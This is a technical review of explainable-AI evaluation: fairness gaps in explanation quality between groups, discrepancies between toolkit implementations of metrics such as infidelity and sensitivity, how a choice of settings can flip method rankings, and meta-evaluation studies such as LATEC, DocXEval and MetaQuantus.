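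Dhaini and colleagues found significant gaps in more than 80% of the GECO runs with models trained from scratch, and concluded that the explanation methods themselves contribute to the disparities. But a model trained from scratch could learn the same shortcut. They also found that, for each model, the methods usually favoured the same gender on the faithfulness metrics, which they take as a sign that the model mostly determines which gender is favoured. An asymmetry in the model would explain this pattern at least as well as a bias in the methods.

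GECO and Stereotypes consist of matched sentences, but Dhaini and colleagues pooled the scores by gender and used the Mann–Whitney U test, which ignores the pairing. A paired test could have compared each sentence with its match. Ignoring the pairing probably made the tests less sensitive rather than more prone to false positives. An unpaired test was appropriate for COMPAS, which has no pairs.

They also do not mention correcting for the number of tests. At a 5% threshold, about 252 of the 5,040 tests would be significant by chance, far fewer than the 3,647 that were, so multiple testing cannot explain the overall result, but it does make individual results less certain. The tests are also far from independent, because many of them use the same explanations, scored with different metrics.

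The COMPAS results give little support to Dhaini and colleagues' suggestion that larger models might reduce disparities. RoBERTa-large had the fewest significant differences, but their accuracy table shows that it gave every defendant the same prediction in all five runs. It had not learned the task, so its explanations are little evidence about larger models that have.

### Where the gaps come from

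A gap in explanation quality between groups can originate in the data, the model or the explanation method, and each source needs a different remedy. Balagopalan and colleagues suspected that gaps arise partly because a person's group can be inferred from the features. When they retrained the intensive-care models on ten features that carry little information about sex, the gaps in accuracy fell to between 0 and 0.6 points, but gaps in AUROC of up to 6.6 points remained for decision trees.

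They also trained neural networks to make more equal predictions. On the law school data, this cut the gap between groups for decision trees from 7.4 points to 0.8. But the fairer network predicted that more than 99% of students would pass the bar exam, and a model that nearly always gives the same answer is easy to imitate for every group.

According to Dhaini and colleagues, *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) studied further causes, including small samples, covariate shift and model complexity. Covariate shift means that the people a model is used on have different features from those it was trained on. For example, a bank's model trained mostly on older applicants may behave erratically for younger ones. LIME's straight-line fit to the model's behaviour would then be less accurate for younger applicants, even though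 LIME treats everyone in the same way. Collecting more data on younger applicants might help more than switching to another attribution method.

Popoola and Sheppard (2026) also discuss proxies in their survey, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. A model without access to race may still use postcodes that correlate with it, and an attribution would then credit the postcode. The explanation would be faithful to the model but could hide race's indirect influence on the decision.

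### Group-level Explanation Stability Disparity

Group-level Explanation Stability Disparity (GESD), from Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *GESD*, applies the standard calculation to stability:

1. Compute a SHAP and a LIME attribution for each person and average the two.
2. Add random noise to the input and replace some features with a baseline value, then compute the averaged attribution again.
3. Add up the absolute changes across all features. Repeat this for many perturbations and call the average change Δ.
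4. Convert it into a stability score, S = 1 / (1 + Δ), where 1 means that the explanation never changes.
5. Average S within each group.

For two groups:

GESD = |S₀ − S₁|

If explanations change by 0.25 for every man and by 1.0 for every woman, the stability scores are 0.8 and 0.5, and GESD is the difference, 0.3. For three or more groups, GESD is the variance of the group scores. The variance of the two scores above is 0.0225, so GESD values for two groups can't be compared with values for three or more.

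Like the Explanation Reliability Index, GESD depends on the scale of the attributions. Dividing all the attributions by 100 lowers GESD from 0.3 to about 0.007 in this example, although the explanations are just as unequal. Scale also affects the average of SHAP and LIME. SHAP returns contributions and LIME returns coefficients, so whichever has the larger numbers will dominate the average.

The perturbations are supposed to leave the model's prediction almost unchanged, but the published algorithm never checks this. Replacing an important feature with its average could easily change the prediction, and then the explanation should change too.

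Popoola and Sheppard tested GESD on four datasets, sampling 100 people from each. They built a training procedure called FEU, which searches for neural networks that do well on accuracy, equal approval rates and GESD together. FEU's GESD ranged from 0.004 to 0.03. A logistic regression model trained on reweighted data did as well or better on all four datasets, with a GESD of 0.002 to 0.01, although it did not optimise for GESD.

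On the reoffending data, the verdict depended on the attribution method. These are the p-values for a difference between the groups:

| Model | SHAP alone | LIME alone | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, reweighted data | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| Neural network from FEU | 0.25 | 0.008 | 0.002 |

Popoola and Sheppard argue that averaging across explanation methods exposes disparities that a single method would miss. This is true for the neural network when compared with SHAP alone, but for logistic regression, averaging hid the difference that appeared with LIME alone. A bank that gives its customers LIME explanations should therefore test LIME itself rather than the average.

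### Explanations that should not depend on the group

In their survey, Popoola and Sheppard propose a single definition that they believe underlies all the existing metrics. Explanations are fair if people who are alike in every relevant feature get the same distribution of explanations, whichever group they belong to:

P(E | relevant features = x, group = a) = P(E | relevant features = x, group = b)

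Here E is the explanation itself, not a score for its quality. The definition also compares like with like, while the standard calculation compares everyone in one group with everyone in the other. The survey classifies metrics by how well they deal with other differences between the groups:

| Metric | What it compares | How it handles other differences between groups |
|---|---|---|
| ΔVEF | Average quality of explanations, as in the standard calculation | It does not |
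| ΔREF | Share of explanations above a quality threshold | It does not |
| GPF-FAE | Attributions of people in different groups | Matches people with similar features |
| EDiff | Attributions before and after changing a person's group | Keeps all other features fixed |
| GESD | Stability of explanations | Perturbs only within a small neighbourhood |
| MESD | Stability across combinations of attributes, such as race and sex | Accounts for the true label and adjusts for small groups |

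Explanations can violate the definition even when the standard calculation finds no gap. Suppose a model penalises debt more heavily for women than for men, and the explanations reflect this accurately. They are equally faithful for both sexes, so the gap is zero. But a man and a woman with the same finances get different explanations, which violates the definition.

In this case, however, the model is at fault, and the explanations correctly show the discrimination. Making them identical would hide it. The definition is therefore better suited to testing whether a model uses features in the same way for both groups than to testing whether its explanations are equally good. Applying it also requires someone to decide which features are relevant and which are only proxies for the group, and people may disagree about features such as postcode.

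Popoola and Sheppard add five requirements for a fair system:

- Similar people get similar explanations.
- Changing only a person's group does not change the explanation.
- The overall distribution of explanations is the same for each group.
- Acting on an explanation costs each group about the same.
- Each group is equally able to understand, contest and use its explanations.

They say that no existing metric covers the last one, which would need studies with real people.

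Another argument is that no audit based only on a model's inputs and outputs can certify fairness. LIME and SHAP query the model with artificial inputs, so a dishonest vendor could build a model that detects these queries and answers them fairly while discriminating against real applicants. A clean audit is therefore not proof of fairness, but this is less of a worry for a bank that built the model itself and has no reason to deceive its own auditors.

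### What the tools leave out

OpenXAI's charts show a standard error for each group, but its fairness comparison does not include a confidence interval for the gap between groups. A bank can calculate one because the software returns a score for every person. The bank would repeatedly resample its records with replacement and recompute the signed gap each time. If those gaps range from well below zero to well above it, the bank cannot tell from the data which group has better explanations.

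Comparing groups on one attribute at a time can also miss gaps that appear only when two attributes are combined. Suppose faithfulness averages 0.6 for young women and older men, and 0.8 for older women and young men. If the four groups are the same size, the averages for women, men, young people and older people are all 0.7, so there is no gap by sex or by age. Balagopalan and colleagues left out such combined groups because the samples would have been too small. MESD is meant to cover these groups, but neither Quantus nor OpenXAI includes it.

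Neither toolkit adjusts group comparisons for the model's confidence, so a user of OpenXAI has to convert the probabilities or match the applicants by hand.

Support for images and text is also poor. OpenXAI handles only tables, and Quantus has no group comparison for any kind of data. Dhaini and colleagues used the language-model library ferret for the attribution methods and some metrics, but wrote their own code for the other four metrics and for the comparison between genders. Images and text are also harder to divide into groups. A table may have a column for sex, but the only clue in a text may be a word such as "actress", and many texts mention several people.

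No tool specifies a threshold above which a gap between groups becomes harmful. In GESD's test on the reoffending data, the gap for the neural network was statistically significant but only 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Balagopalan and colleagues estimated the harm by simulating an admissions officer who relies on a model and its explanations. They varied the fidelity gap from 0 to 15 points and found that unequal explanations could lead to more than 200 wrong decisions among 60,000 law school applicants, or about 0.3%. But they based the officer's behaviour on experiments with a different task, and they call for studies with real decision-makers. Without such studies, a bank has little basis for setting its limit at, say, 0.02 rather than 0.05.

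## Why the same metric gives different numbers in different software

Several toolkits offer metrics with the same names, but a score of 2 in one can correspond to a score in the tens of thousands in another. The differences come mostly from settings that users rarely check, and some of these settings change which attribution method ranks first.

### One digit in four programs

Le and colleagues compared implementations of infidelity, the squared error between the drop in output that an attribution predicts and the actual drop. They took one handwritten digit from MNIST and explained a classifier's prediction for it with three methods: Integrated Gradients, GradientShap (which estimates SHAP values from gradients) and Saliency (the plain gradient). They then scored the same three explanations with the original code from Yeh and colleagues and with three toolkits. Lower scores are better:

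| Software | Integrated Gradients | GradientShap | Saliency | Saliency ÷ Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | 1.21 | 1.56 | 10.02 | 8.3 |
| InterpretDL | 2.36 | 3.19 | 13.81 | 5.9 |
| Captum | 5,735 | 7,098 | 7,423 | 1.3 |
| Quantus | 24,780 | 25,635 | 5,356,752 | 216 |

All four programs rank the methods in the same order, but the gaps between the scores differ widely. Saliency scores only slightly worse than GradientShap in Captum but about 200 times worse in Quantus.

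One image can prove, by counterexample, that scores from different programs are not interchangeable, but it can't show that the order of the methods is reliable. Integrated Gradients and GradientShap are closely related methods, and their Quantus scores differ by only 3%. Le and colleagues report no repeat runs that would show how much the scores vary by chance. If Saliency was bound to come last, there was a one in eight chance that all three toolkits would match the original code's order for the other two methods by luck.

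### Where a factor of 20,000 comes from

Le and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the toolkits' different default perturbations. These probably contributed, but another difference fits the numbers better. The original code and InterpretDL multiply each attribution by a constant before they compute the error:

β = average of (predicted drop × actual drop) / average of (predicted drop)²

This scaling constant fits the predicted drops to the actual ones as closely as possible, so an attribution with the right proportions but the wrong scale still scores well. It also limits how bad a score can get, because the rescaled error can't exceed the average squared drop in the output.

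Captum offers the same rescaling but leaves it off by default, and Quantus does not list it among its settings. Without rescaling, the score has no upper limit. For the lending rule max(x1, x2) + 0.5·x3, attribution B = (0, 0, 1) has an infidelity of 0.083 if the tester removes one feature at a time. Multiplying B by 100 raises the infidelity to about 3,300, while the rescaled score is 0 in both cases. The two programs that always rescale gave scores between 1 and 14, and the two that do not rescale by default gave scores in the thousands or millions.

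The rescaling is in the official code but not in the published paper, so software that correctly implements the paper's formula will give different numbers from the official code.

Le and colleagues say they used default settings, but the defaults do not fully determine the calculation. According to Captum's *Metrics* page, users must supply their own perturbation for infidelity. The page's example adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.003, which is unlikely to have produced a score of 5,735 unless the attributions were enormous. InterpretDL's smallest square is 32 pixels wide and an MNIST image is only 28, so the current code could not fit a square onto the image without first enlarging it, which InterpretDL does by default.

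Several other choices affect the score:

- The replacement value. Quantus covers patches of the image with black. MNIST digits are white on black, so a black patch on the background changes nothing, and every attribution gets a perfect score for that patch. InterpretDL uses grey, which changes the background as well.
- The units. InterpretDL records only whether each pixel changed, which suits contributions such as those from Integrated Gradients. Quantus multiplies the attribution by the size of the change, which suits rates such as Saliency. Either choice is wrong for one of the methods in the comparison. Captum supports both and explains which attributions each one suits.
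- The model's output. InterpretDL follows the original code in using logits rather than probabilities. A probability cannot drop by more than 1, so with probabilities none of the rescaled scores in the table could have exceeded 1.

Taking absolute values can turn a correct attribution into a wrong one. Suppose debts lowered an applicant's estimated probability of repaying by 0.30, a short time in the job lowered it by 0.05, and savings raised it by 0.10. The attribution (−0.30, −0.05, 0.10) correctly implies that removing the debts raises the estimate by 0.30. After the software takes absolute values, the attribution implies a fall of 0.30 instead, which gives a squared error of 0.36. A deletion test that removes the largest values first would also start with debts instead of savings.

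How software combines scores from many inputs also affects the result. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues compared 13 attribution methods on eight image classifiers in *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026). One method had an average max-sensitivity of 73.5 on one classifier and 0.6 on another. The higher average was partly due to a few images with extreme scores, so Nishankar and colleagues recommend medians in such cases. Quantus returns a separate score for each input, so users can check for extreme values before averaging.

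### Captum and Quantus side by side

The table compares the current defaults for infidelity and for the sensitivity metric that each toolkit bases on the same paper:

| Setting | Captum | Quantus |
|---|---|---|
| **Infidelity** | | |
| Perturbation | None; the user supplies one | Black squares, 4 pixels wide |
| Perturbed samples | 10 | 10 |
| Rescaling by β | Optional, off | Not listed |
| Absolute values | No option | Optional, off |
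| Data | Any that the user can perturb | Images |
| **Sensitivity** | | |
| Perturbation | Uniform noise of up to 0.02 | Gaussian noise, with a bound of 0.2 |
| Perturbed samples | 10 | 200 |
| Summary of the samples | Maximum | Maximum |
| Division | By the size of the original explanation | By a norm; the documentation does not specify of what |

Captum and Quantus use "normalise" to mean different things. In Captum's infidelity function, it means rescaling by β, while in Quantus it means dividing the attributions by their largest value, which doesn't fit them to the model's output. Turning on both options would therefore not make the scores comparable.

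For sensitivity, Quantus uses a noise setting 10 times as large as Captum's and draws 20 times as many samples. Both differences tend to increase the largest change found in the attribution, so the same attribution method may look less stable in Quantus.

In the current code, Captum's sensitivity metric takes the maximum over the samples, so its closest match in Quantus is Max-Sensitivity. Le and colleagues write that it is the same as Avg-Sensitivity, which Quantus lists as a separate metric. If nine perturbations change an explanation by 0.1 and a tenth perturbation changes it by 1.1, the average is 0.2 but the maximum is 1.1.

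Captum's version is also a different metric from the one in the paper by Yeh and colleagues, because it divides by the size of the original explanation. When the gradient for the lending rule switches from (1, 0, 0.5) to (0, 1, 0.5), the paper's formula gives 1.41 and Captum's gives 1.26. The division makes it easier to compare methods whose attributions have different scales.

Documentation can also misstate a tool's defaults. In Quantus, the function definition for Max-Sensitivity turns normalisation off by default, but the description of that setting lists it as on. Someone who used the default and copied the description into a paper would report the wrong setting.

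### When the attributions themselves differ

The software that computes the attributions can also differ, before any metric is applied. Peter, Gumpfer and colleagues tested this on heart recordings in *Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification* (2026). They trained a network to detect a disorder of the heart's electrical conduction, then ran Integrated Gradients in two tools, one that uses Captum's code and one that uses the Zennit library. Both runs used a baseline of zero and 50 steps along the path.

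The rank correlation between the two sets of attributions averaged −0.14 over 443 recordings and never exceeded 0.5. The other four attribution methods in the comparison gave identical results in different tools when the settings matched.

Peter and colleagues do not identify why the results differ. Integrated Gradients has an exact formula, so two tools using the same baseline and number of steps should give nearly the same answer. One tool may have explained a different output of the network, or left out the final multiplication by the input. Only the Zennit version highlighted the M-shaped pattern that doctors associate with the disorder, which makes it more plausible but not necessarily more faithful. A completeness check would be a better way to find the fault than looking for this pattern.

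### How one setting reverses a ranking

Le and colleagues conclude that scores from different toolkits should not be compared directly, but that comparisons within one toolkit are still valuable. This advice is reasonable, but even within one toolkit, a single setting can change which explanation method scores best.

For example, under the lending rule, the applicant has a job, a guarantor and savings, and scores 1.5. The baseline is zero, attribution A is (1, 0, 0.5), and attribution B is (0, 0, 1).

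Suppose the tester removes one feature at random. The actual drops are 0 for the job, 0 for the guarantor and 0.5 for savings. A wrongly predicts a drop of 1 for the job and gets the other two right, so its infidelity is 1/3, or 0.333. B's only error is predicting a drop of 1 for savings instead of 0.5, so it scores better, with an infidelity of 0.25/3, or 0.083.

If the tester removes all three features, the score drops by 1.5. A's values add up to 1.5, so its infidelity is 0. B's add up to 1, so its infidelity is 0.25, and A scores better.

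| Features removed at once | A | B | A, rescaled by β | B, rescaled by β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.333 | 0.083 | 0.067 | 0 |
| Two | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.119 | 0.333 |
| Three | 0 | 0.250 | 0 | 0 |

Even after rescaling, B does better when the tester removes one feature, and A does better when the tester removes two. When the tester removes all three, there is only one drop to predict, so rescaling can make almost any attribution match it.

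Patch size in an image toolkit plays the same role as the number of features removed here. All the numbers in the table are correct values of infidelity, because Yeh and colleagues deliberately allow many kinds of perturbation. Two researchers could therefore use the same software, model and attributions, follow the definition exactly and still recommend different explanations.

### Choosing settings to choose the winner

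Researchers who can choose a metric's settings can also look for settings that favour a preferred method. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström tried this in *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (2024) with a deletion score, where lower is better. They limited themselves to 18 combinations of settings common in the literature: three patch sizes, three ways of replacing pixels (two kinds of noise, and blurring), and attributions with or without normalisation.

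On MNIST, changing the replacement from uniform noise to blurring reversed the ranking of Saliency and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Saliency scored 20.23 and LRP 25.19 with noise, compared with 22.96 and 19.31 with blurring.

They then searched for settings that would help one method and hurt the others. On a dataset of small chest X-rays, they could make any of the three methods win:

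| Settings | LRP | Saliency | KernelSHAP | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 21.31 | 23.28 | 22.06 | LRP |
| Chosen to favour LRP | 43.53 | 47.42 | 45.30 | LRP |
| Chosen to favour Saliency | 25.86 | 19.61 | 19.99 | Saliency |
| Chosen to favour KernelSHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | 19.55 | KernelSHAP |

A researcher could report only one of these rows without inventing data or using an unusual setting. This could also happen without bad intent, since researchers usually pick settings by judgement or copy them from earlier studies.

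Some changes in score are less meaningful than they look. On MNIST, the settings chosen to favour Saliency roughly doubled the scores of all three methods. Halving the patch size would have this effect if the software summed scores across steps instead of averaging them. Saliency's lead over KernelSHAP grew from 3.7 points to 7.7, but hardly changed as a percentage.

Even deliberately chosen settings can change the results only so much. On ImageNet, Saliency scored best under both the standard settings and those chosen to favour its rivals. Localisation metrics are harder to manipulate than faithfulness metrics because they usually have at most one setting.

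To make the results depend less on any one choice of settings, Wickstrøm and colleagues propose ranking the methods under every combination of settings and averaging the ranks. Across their four datasets, LRP came first with an average of 0.29, followed by KernelSHAP with 0.31 and Saliency with 0.41, where lower is better. Saliency had ranked first on three of the four datasets under the standard settings, so averaging reverses the conclusion about it. The difference between LRP and KernelSHAP is too small to mean much, because the ranks varied widely between settings.

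Averaging over settings makes it pointless to search for one lucky combination, but here it takes 18 times as much computing, and someone still has to choose which settings to include. Two of the three replacements were kinds of noise, so noise made up two thirds of the average. Including a second kind of blurring could have changed the ranking.

### What this means for leaderboards

A leaderboard can rank attribution methods fairly only if every entry uses the same software version and settings. Le and colleagues describe OpenXAI's leaderboard as a website where developers submit their own scores. If the rules didn't specify the settings, a developer could try all 18 combinations and submit the best result.

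Fixing the settings prevents this, but it lets the organisers decide the winner, as the chest X-ray results show. Developers can also tune their methods to a fixed test. A better leaderboard would have its organisers run the submitted methods under several reasonable settings and publish all the results. Readers could then see which methods do well under every setting and which depend on a particular one. Wickstrøm and colleagues suggest an open database of standardised results, built with tools such as Quantus and OpenXAI.

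### Reporting settings and testing the software

The simplest remedy is for researchers to report the toolkit's version and all the settings. Le and colleagues recommend this, and consider comparisons between papers meaningless without it. Nishankar and colleagues, for example, report that they used Quantus 0.6, converted all attributions to absolute values and scaled them from 0 to 1. They also cut the runs for faithfulness correlation from 100 to 20, used only three samples for max-sensitivity, and restricted their conclusion about faithfulness correlation to this configuration.

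Quantus' *Getting Started* guide shows a command that lists a metric's settings, which makes such reporting easier. Quantus also warns users when they create a metric that its settings may strongly affect the result, though they can turn these warnings off. But the list may be incomplete, because users choose between logits and probabilities when they run the metric, and Quantus does not save that choice with the other settings. Researchers should therefore publish the full script as well.

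Le and colleagues also ask developers to test their toolkits against each other and against the original code. Peter and colleagues found 52 metrics in three toolkits that support time series, but could compare independent implementations of only one, which measures how well an attribution matches a known region. The two versions agreed, as expected for a metric with few settings. The third toolkit takes its metrics from Quantus, so comparing those two would not be an independent check.

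Small examples with hand-calculated answers would make such tests easier. Any general implementation of infidelity should return 0.333 for A and 0.083 for B when it removes each feature of the lending rule once, without rescaling. A different answer would indicate a bug or an undocumented setting before anyone used the software on a real model.

### The XAI Evaluation Card

*Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (Gipiškis and Kurasova, 2026) proposes a standard form, the XAI Evaluation Card, for documenting new metrics in the papers that introduce them. Its 12 fields include the quality the metric is meant to measure, what it assumes, when it fails and how it relates to other metrics.

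The most unusual field, "gaming risk", describes how a method could get a good score without giving better explanations. In the example card, which covers the deletion metric, this risk is the out-of-distribution problem, where a method could select pixels whose removal makes the image look unnatural. According to the card, the score is also highly sensitive to the replacement value.

Having to describe on a metric's card how an attribution method could game the metric could expose weaknesses before the metric becomes popular. An honest card for max-sensitivity, for example, would state that a constant explanation gets a perfect score. But this part of the card doesn't cover gaming by the person running the test, and Wickstrøm and colleagues showed that this person can game the result by choosing the settings.

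The card has no field for the software version, the settings used or whether higher scores are better. Without that last field, the card's own example is confusing, because it describes a method as gaming the deletion metric with a *high* score, although lower is better in the original version. The card also would not have explained why Integrated Gradients scored 1.21 in one program and 24,780 in another.

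Gipiškis and Kurasova suggest introducing the card at workshops first and adding it to the reproducibility checklists that major conferences already use. Conferences could also use those checklists to ask researchers who use an existing metric which version and settings they used, and how many other settings they tried before choosing the ones they reported.

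## How far metrics agree, and how metrics are themselves tested

Attribution methods often give different explanations of the same prediction, which Krishna and colleagues called the "disagreement problem". According to Sarpong and Commey's summary, Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

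Metrics can't always settle such conflicts, because metrics for the same quality can rank the same explanations in opposite orders, as comprehensiveness and sufficiency did with attributions A and B of the lending rule. A bank that doesn't know which metric to trust has no obvious way to choose an attribution method. Several studies have measured how often such disagreements occur on real models.

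### Four attribution methods on 10,000 images

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) adapts a method from psychological testing that checks whether different examiners reach the same results. Each image corresponds to an examiner, and one metric is used to rank several attribution methods on each image. If the metric is consistent, most images should produce the same ranking.

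They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, and explained its predictions for all 10,000 test images. The four attribution methods were the plain gradient, gradient times input, a version of SHAP for deep networks, and deep Taylor decomposition, which passes relevance back through the layers. As a control, they added an edge detector, which draws outlines without using the network at all. They scored the results with three metrics:

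- AOPC, the average drop in the score as the highest-ranked pixels disappear (higher is better)
- the same calculation starting with the lowest-ranked pixels (lower is better)
- the correlation between each pixel's attribution and the drop from removing that pixel alone (higher is better)

The measure of consistency was Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

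Alpha is 1 if every image produces the same ranking and 0 if the rankings are random, and researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable. The highest value was 0.48, for AOPC over 100 pixels. Excluding the edge detector, which was easy to rank consistently, lowered it to 0.37. Alpha for the one-pixel correlation was as low as 0.04.

These values are a reason not to judge a single explanation by its score. They matter less for choosing a method for general use, because averages over 10,000 images are precise. They also don't prove that the metrics are flawed, since the best attribution method may really differ between images.

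Tomsett and colleagues then checked whether different metrics agreed about the same attribution method across images. The table gives the lowest and highest correlations among the five methods, including the edge detector:

| Metrics compared | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| One-pixel correlation and AOPC, highest-ranked first | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| One-pixel correlation and AOPC, lowest-ranked first | −0.22 | −0.09 |
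| AOPC, highest-ranked first and lowest-ranked first | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| AOPC with two different replacement colours | 0.57 | 0.77 |

They conclude that the metrics do not, in general, measure the same thing. The signs of the correlations may be misleading, because lower scores are better when the test removes the lowest-ranked pixels first, and the paper does not mention reversing those scores. If the correlations use the raw scores, the −0.22 indicates weak agreement and the 0.77 for SHAP in the third row indicates strong disagreement, because SHAP tended to do badly on one version for the images where it did well on the other. A likely reason is that the network's confidence on some images drops easily whichever pixels the test removes.

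The average rankings of the methods also depended on the order in which pixels were replaced. Replacing the lowest-ranked pixels first put the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition at the top and gradient times input last, roughly the reverse of the ranking when the highest-ranked pixels were replaced first. Edge-like maps give low values to large areas of flat colour, and replacing those areas removes little information, so the edge detector scored among the best even though it does not use the model.

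Tomsett and colleagues used only one model and one task, and they present their results as proof that metrics can be unreliable, not that they always are. Barr and colleagues documented further conflicts in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* (2023), which Shanklin and colleagues cite as evidence that an explanation can score as faithful on one metric but not on another.

### LATEC: 17 attribution methods and 20 metrics

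*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest comparison so far. Its benchmark, LATEC, applies 11 faithfulness metrics, six stability metrics and three complexity metrics to 17 attribution methods. It covers images, three-dimensional medical data and point clouds (objects represented as sets of points in space), with three datasets and three models for each. This gives 7,560 combinations, each scored on 50 inputs.

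The study ranked the attribution methods on each metric and measured how much each method's rank varied between metrics. On the medical data, the ranks from the faithfulness metrics had an average standard deviation of 3.1 and 3.4 for two convolutional networks and 3.6 for a transformer. Random ranks would give about 4.0 for the 14 methods that work on convolutional networks and 4.9 for all 17. The metrics therefore agreed only slightly more than chance would predict.

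Klein and colleagues also tested whether each method's ranks varied significantly less than they would by chance. For images, they did in a large majority of cases for KernelSHAP, DeepLIFT SHAP and Expected Gradients, which is similar to Integrated Gradients but averages over many baselines. For occlusion, gradient times input, DeepLIFT and ScoreCAM (which highlights coarse regions), only about 27% of cases passed the test. At the threshold used, about 10% would pass by chance. However, the test can easily miss real agreement because each quality has only 3 to 11 metrics.

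Metrics can agree that a method performs poorly. Seven of the 11 faithfulness metrics ranked KernelSHAP 15th or lower for images. The metrics disagreed sharply on LRP Attention, a method for transformers that filters the network's attention weights by relevance. It came first on pixel flipping, region perturbation and ROAD, but 16th or 17th on three other faithfulness metrics, including faithfulness correlation. A researcher who used only one of these metrics could have recommended or rejected the method, depending on which one they chose.

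The stability metrics split just as sharply. These are the ranks of three methods for images, where 1 is best:

| Method | Local Lipschitz | Max-sensitivity | Continuity | RIS | ROS | RRS | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected Gradients | 9 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4.2 |
| Plain gradient | 7 | 8 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 1 | 13 | 11 | 12 | 12 | 8.3 |

Integrated Gradients is the most stable method on two of the metrics and among the less stable on the other four. In OpenXAI's tests on tabular data, it had the best average RIS and ROS, so a method's rank on the same metric can change greatly with the kind of data.

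Some of the agreement in LATEC is suspicious. On the medical data, faithfulness correlation and two related metrics gave identical ranks to all 17 methods. Most of those ranks also follow the order of the methods in the results table. For example, LIME, KernelSHAP, the plain gradient and gradient times input are listed consecutively and rank 3rd, 4th, 5th and 6th. Many of the scores may have been tied or missing, and the software may have ranked those methods in the order they were listed.

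The three complexity metrics agreed most, but Klein and colleagues trust them least. These metrics rated maps that highlight one compact region as more complex than maps with a few scattered pixels, although the compact maps look simpler to a person. The metrics agree because they all treat each pixel separately and ignore whether the highlighted pixels are next to each other.

Klein and colleagues report that rankings usually carry over between datasets and between models, except for LRP and methods that highlight coarse regions. Nishankar and colleagues, however, found that rankings from convolutional networks do not reliably transfer to transformers. Their evidence on this point is better because they tested seven transformer designs, while LATEC has one for each kind of data. They also found that faithfulness correlation barely separated the methods.

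### DocXEval: metrics that mostly agree

Metrics agreed better in a study of models that read scanned documents. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 13 attribution methods with 17 metrics on four models and eight datasets. The models classified documents, labelled individual words (such as the total on a receipt) or answered questions about a page.

Saifullah and colleagues calculated rank correlations between the metrics across all datasets, models and methods:

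- AOPC, faithfulness correlation, sufficiency and two other removal metrics correlated strongly with each other.
- Sensitivity-n correlated moderately with the other faithfulness metrics, at about 0.5 to 0.65.
- Infidelity and monotonicity did not correlate with any other faithfulness metric.
- Three of the four complexity metrics correlated moderately, at about 0.54 to 0.66. The fourth, which runs the model on altered inputs, had almost no correlation with them.

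The two outliers, monotonicity and infidelity, failed because they gave most explanations nearly the same score. The version of monotonicity tested returns 1 if the model's score changes steadily in one direction and 0 otherwise. A little noise breaks the pattern, so the metric nearly always returned 0. Infidelity gave almost the same score to every method except the two based on attention.

This version of infidelity, which adds noise to the whole input, could not distinguish between the methods on these models. Removing whole words might have worked better. A metric that gives every method the same score can't correlate with anything, so these results do not show that infidelity measures the wrong thing. Saifullah and colleagues limit their conclusion about both metrics to this setting.

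The study's design may explain some of the strong agreement. All the removal metrics used the same feature groups (whole words and image patches) and the same baseline values, so they altered the input in similar ways. The attribution methods used these groups and baselines too. This may have helped occlusion, which replaces parts of the input and records the change, rank first for faithfulness. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the model's raw attention weights also did well and don't depend on a baseline.

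Many differences between methods were not statistically significant, even when the methods' average ranks were far apart. Saifullah and colleagues therefore advise testing on several datasets and models before preferring one method to another.

### Testing a metric against random explanations

Agreement between metrics is indirect evidence at best, so some researchers test the metrics themselves, which they call meta-evaluation. The simplest test checks whether a metric rates real explanations above random ones. According to Shanklin and colleagues, Chan and colleagues (2022) compared metrics by counting how often each one rated a faithful explanation above a random one.

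This test assumes the tester already knows which explanations are faithful. If the explanations come from an ordinary attribution method, a metric could fail the test because it correctly scored the method as no better than chance on some inputs.

Passing is also easy, because a localisation metric would usually score an outline of the object higher than random noise, even if the model relied on the background. Tomsett and colleagues' results show why it is useful to add a tidy but uninformative control, such as an edge detector. When the lowest-ranked pixels were removed first, gradient times input and SHAP had worse AOPC scores than random orderings, and the edge detector had the best score. The two methods' poor scores came partly from images where the network was very confident. Among the 1,600 images with a confidence of 0.8 or less, both methods did better than random.

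### MetaQuantus: small and large disturbances

Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, argue that nobody can directly test whether a metric is valid, meaning that it measures what it should. This would require knowing how good each explanation really is. But a tester can check whether the metric is reliable, and their open-source tool, MetaQuantus, looks for two kinds of failure:

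1. Score the explanations with the metric as usual.
2. Change the input or the model's parameters slightly, so that the predicted class stays the same, and repeat the scoring. The scores should hardly change. The paper calls this noise resilience.
3. Disrupt the input or the model with large random changes and repeat the scoring. The scores should now change clearly. The paper calls this adversary reactivity.

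The tester perturbs only the input and the model because the effect of these changes on the prediction can be observed. If the tester altered the explanation directly, nobody could tell whether the change was meaningfully small or large.

Step 2 assumes that a model's behaviour is unchanged if its predicted class is unchanged, but the probability of that class can still rise from 0.51 to 0.99. The explanation may also get worse after a small disturbance, in which case a good metric's score *should* change. Step 3 assumes that disruption makes the explanation worse, but an attribution method can describe a random model just as faithfully as a trained one.

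A useless metric can pass both checks. For example, a metric that ignores the explanation and returns the model's confidence in its original prediction would look reliable, because that confidence usually changes little after a small disturbance and a lot after a large one. Hedström and colleagues present the checks as tests of reliability and do not claim that they rule out useless metrics. Failing the checks is more informative than passing them, because a metric whose scores vary arbitrarily cannot be valid.

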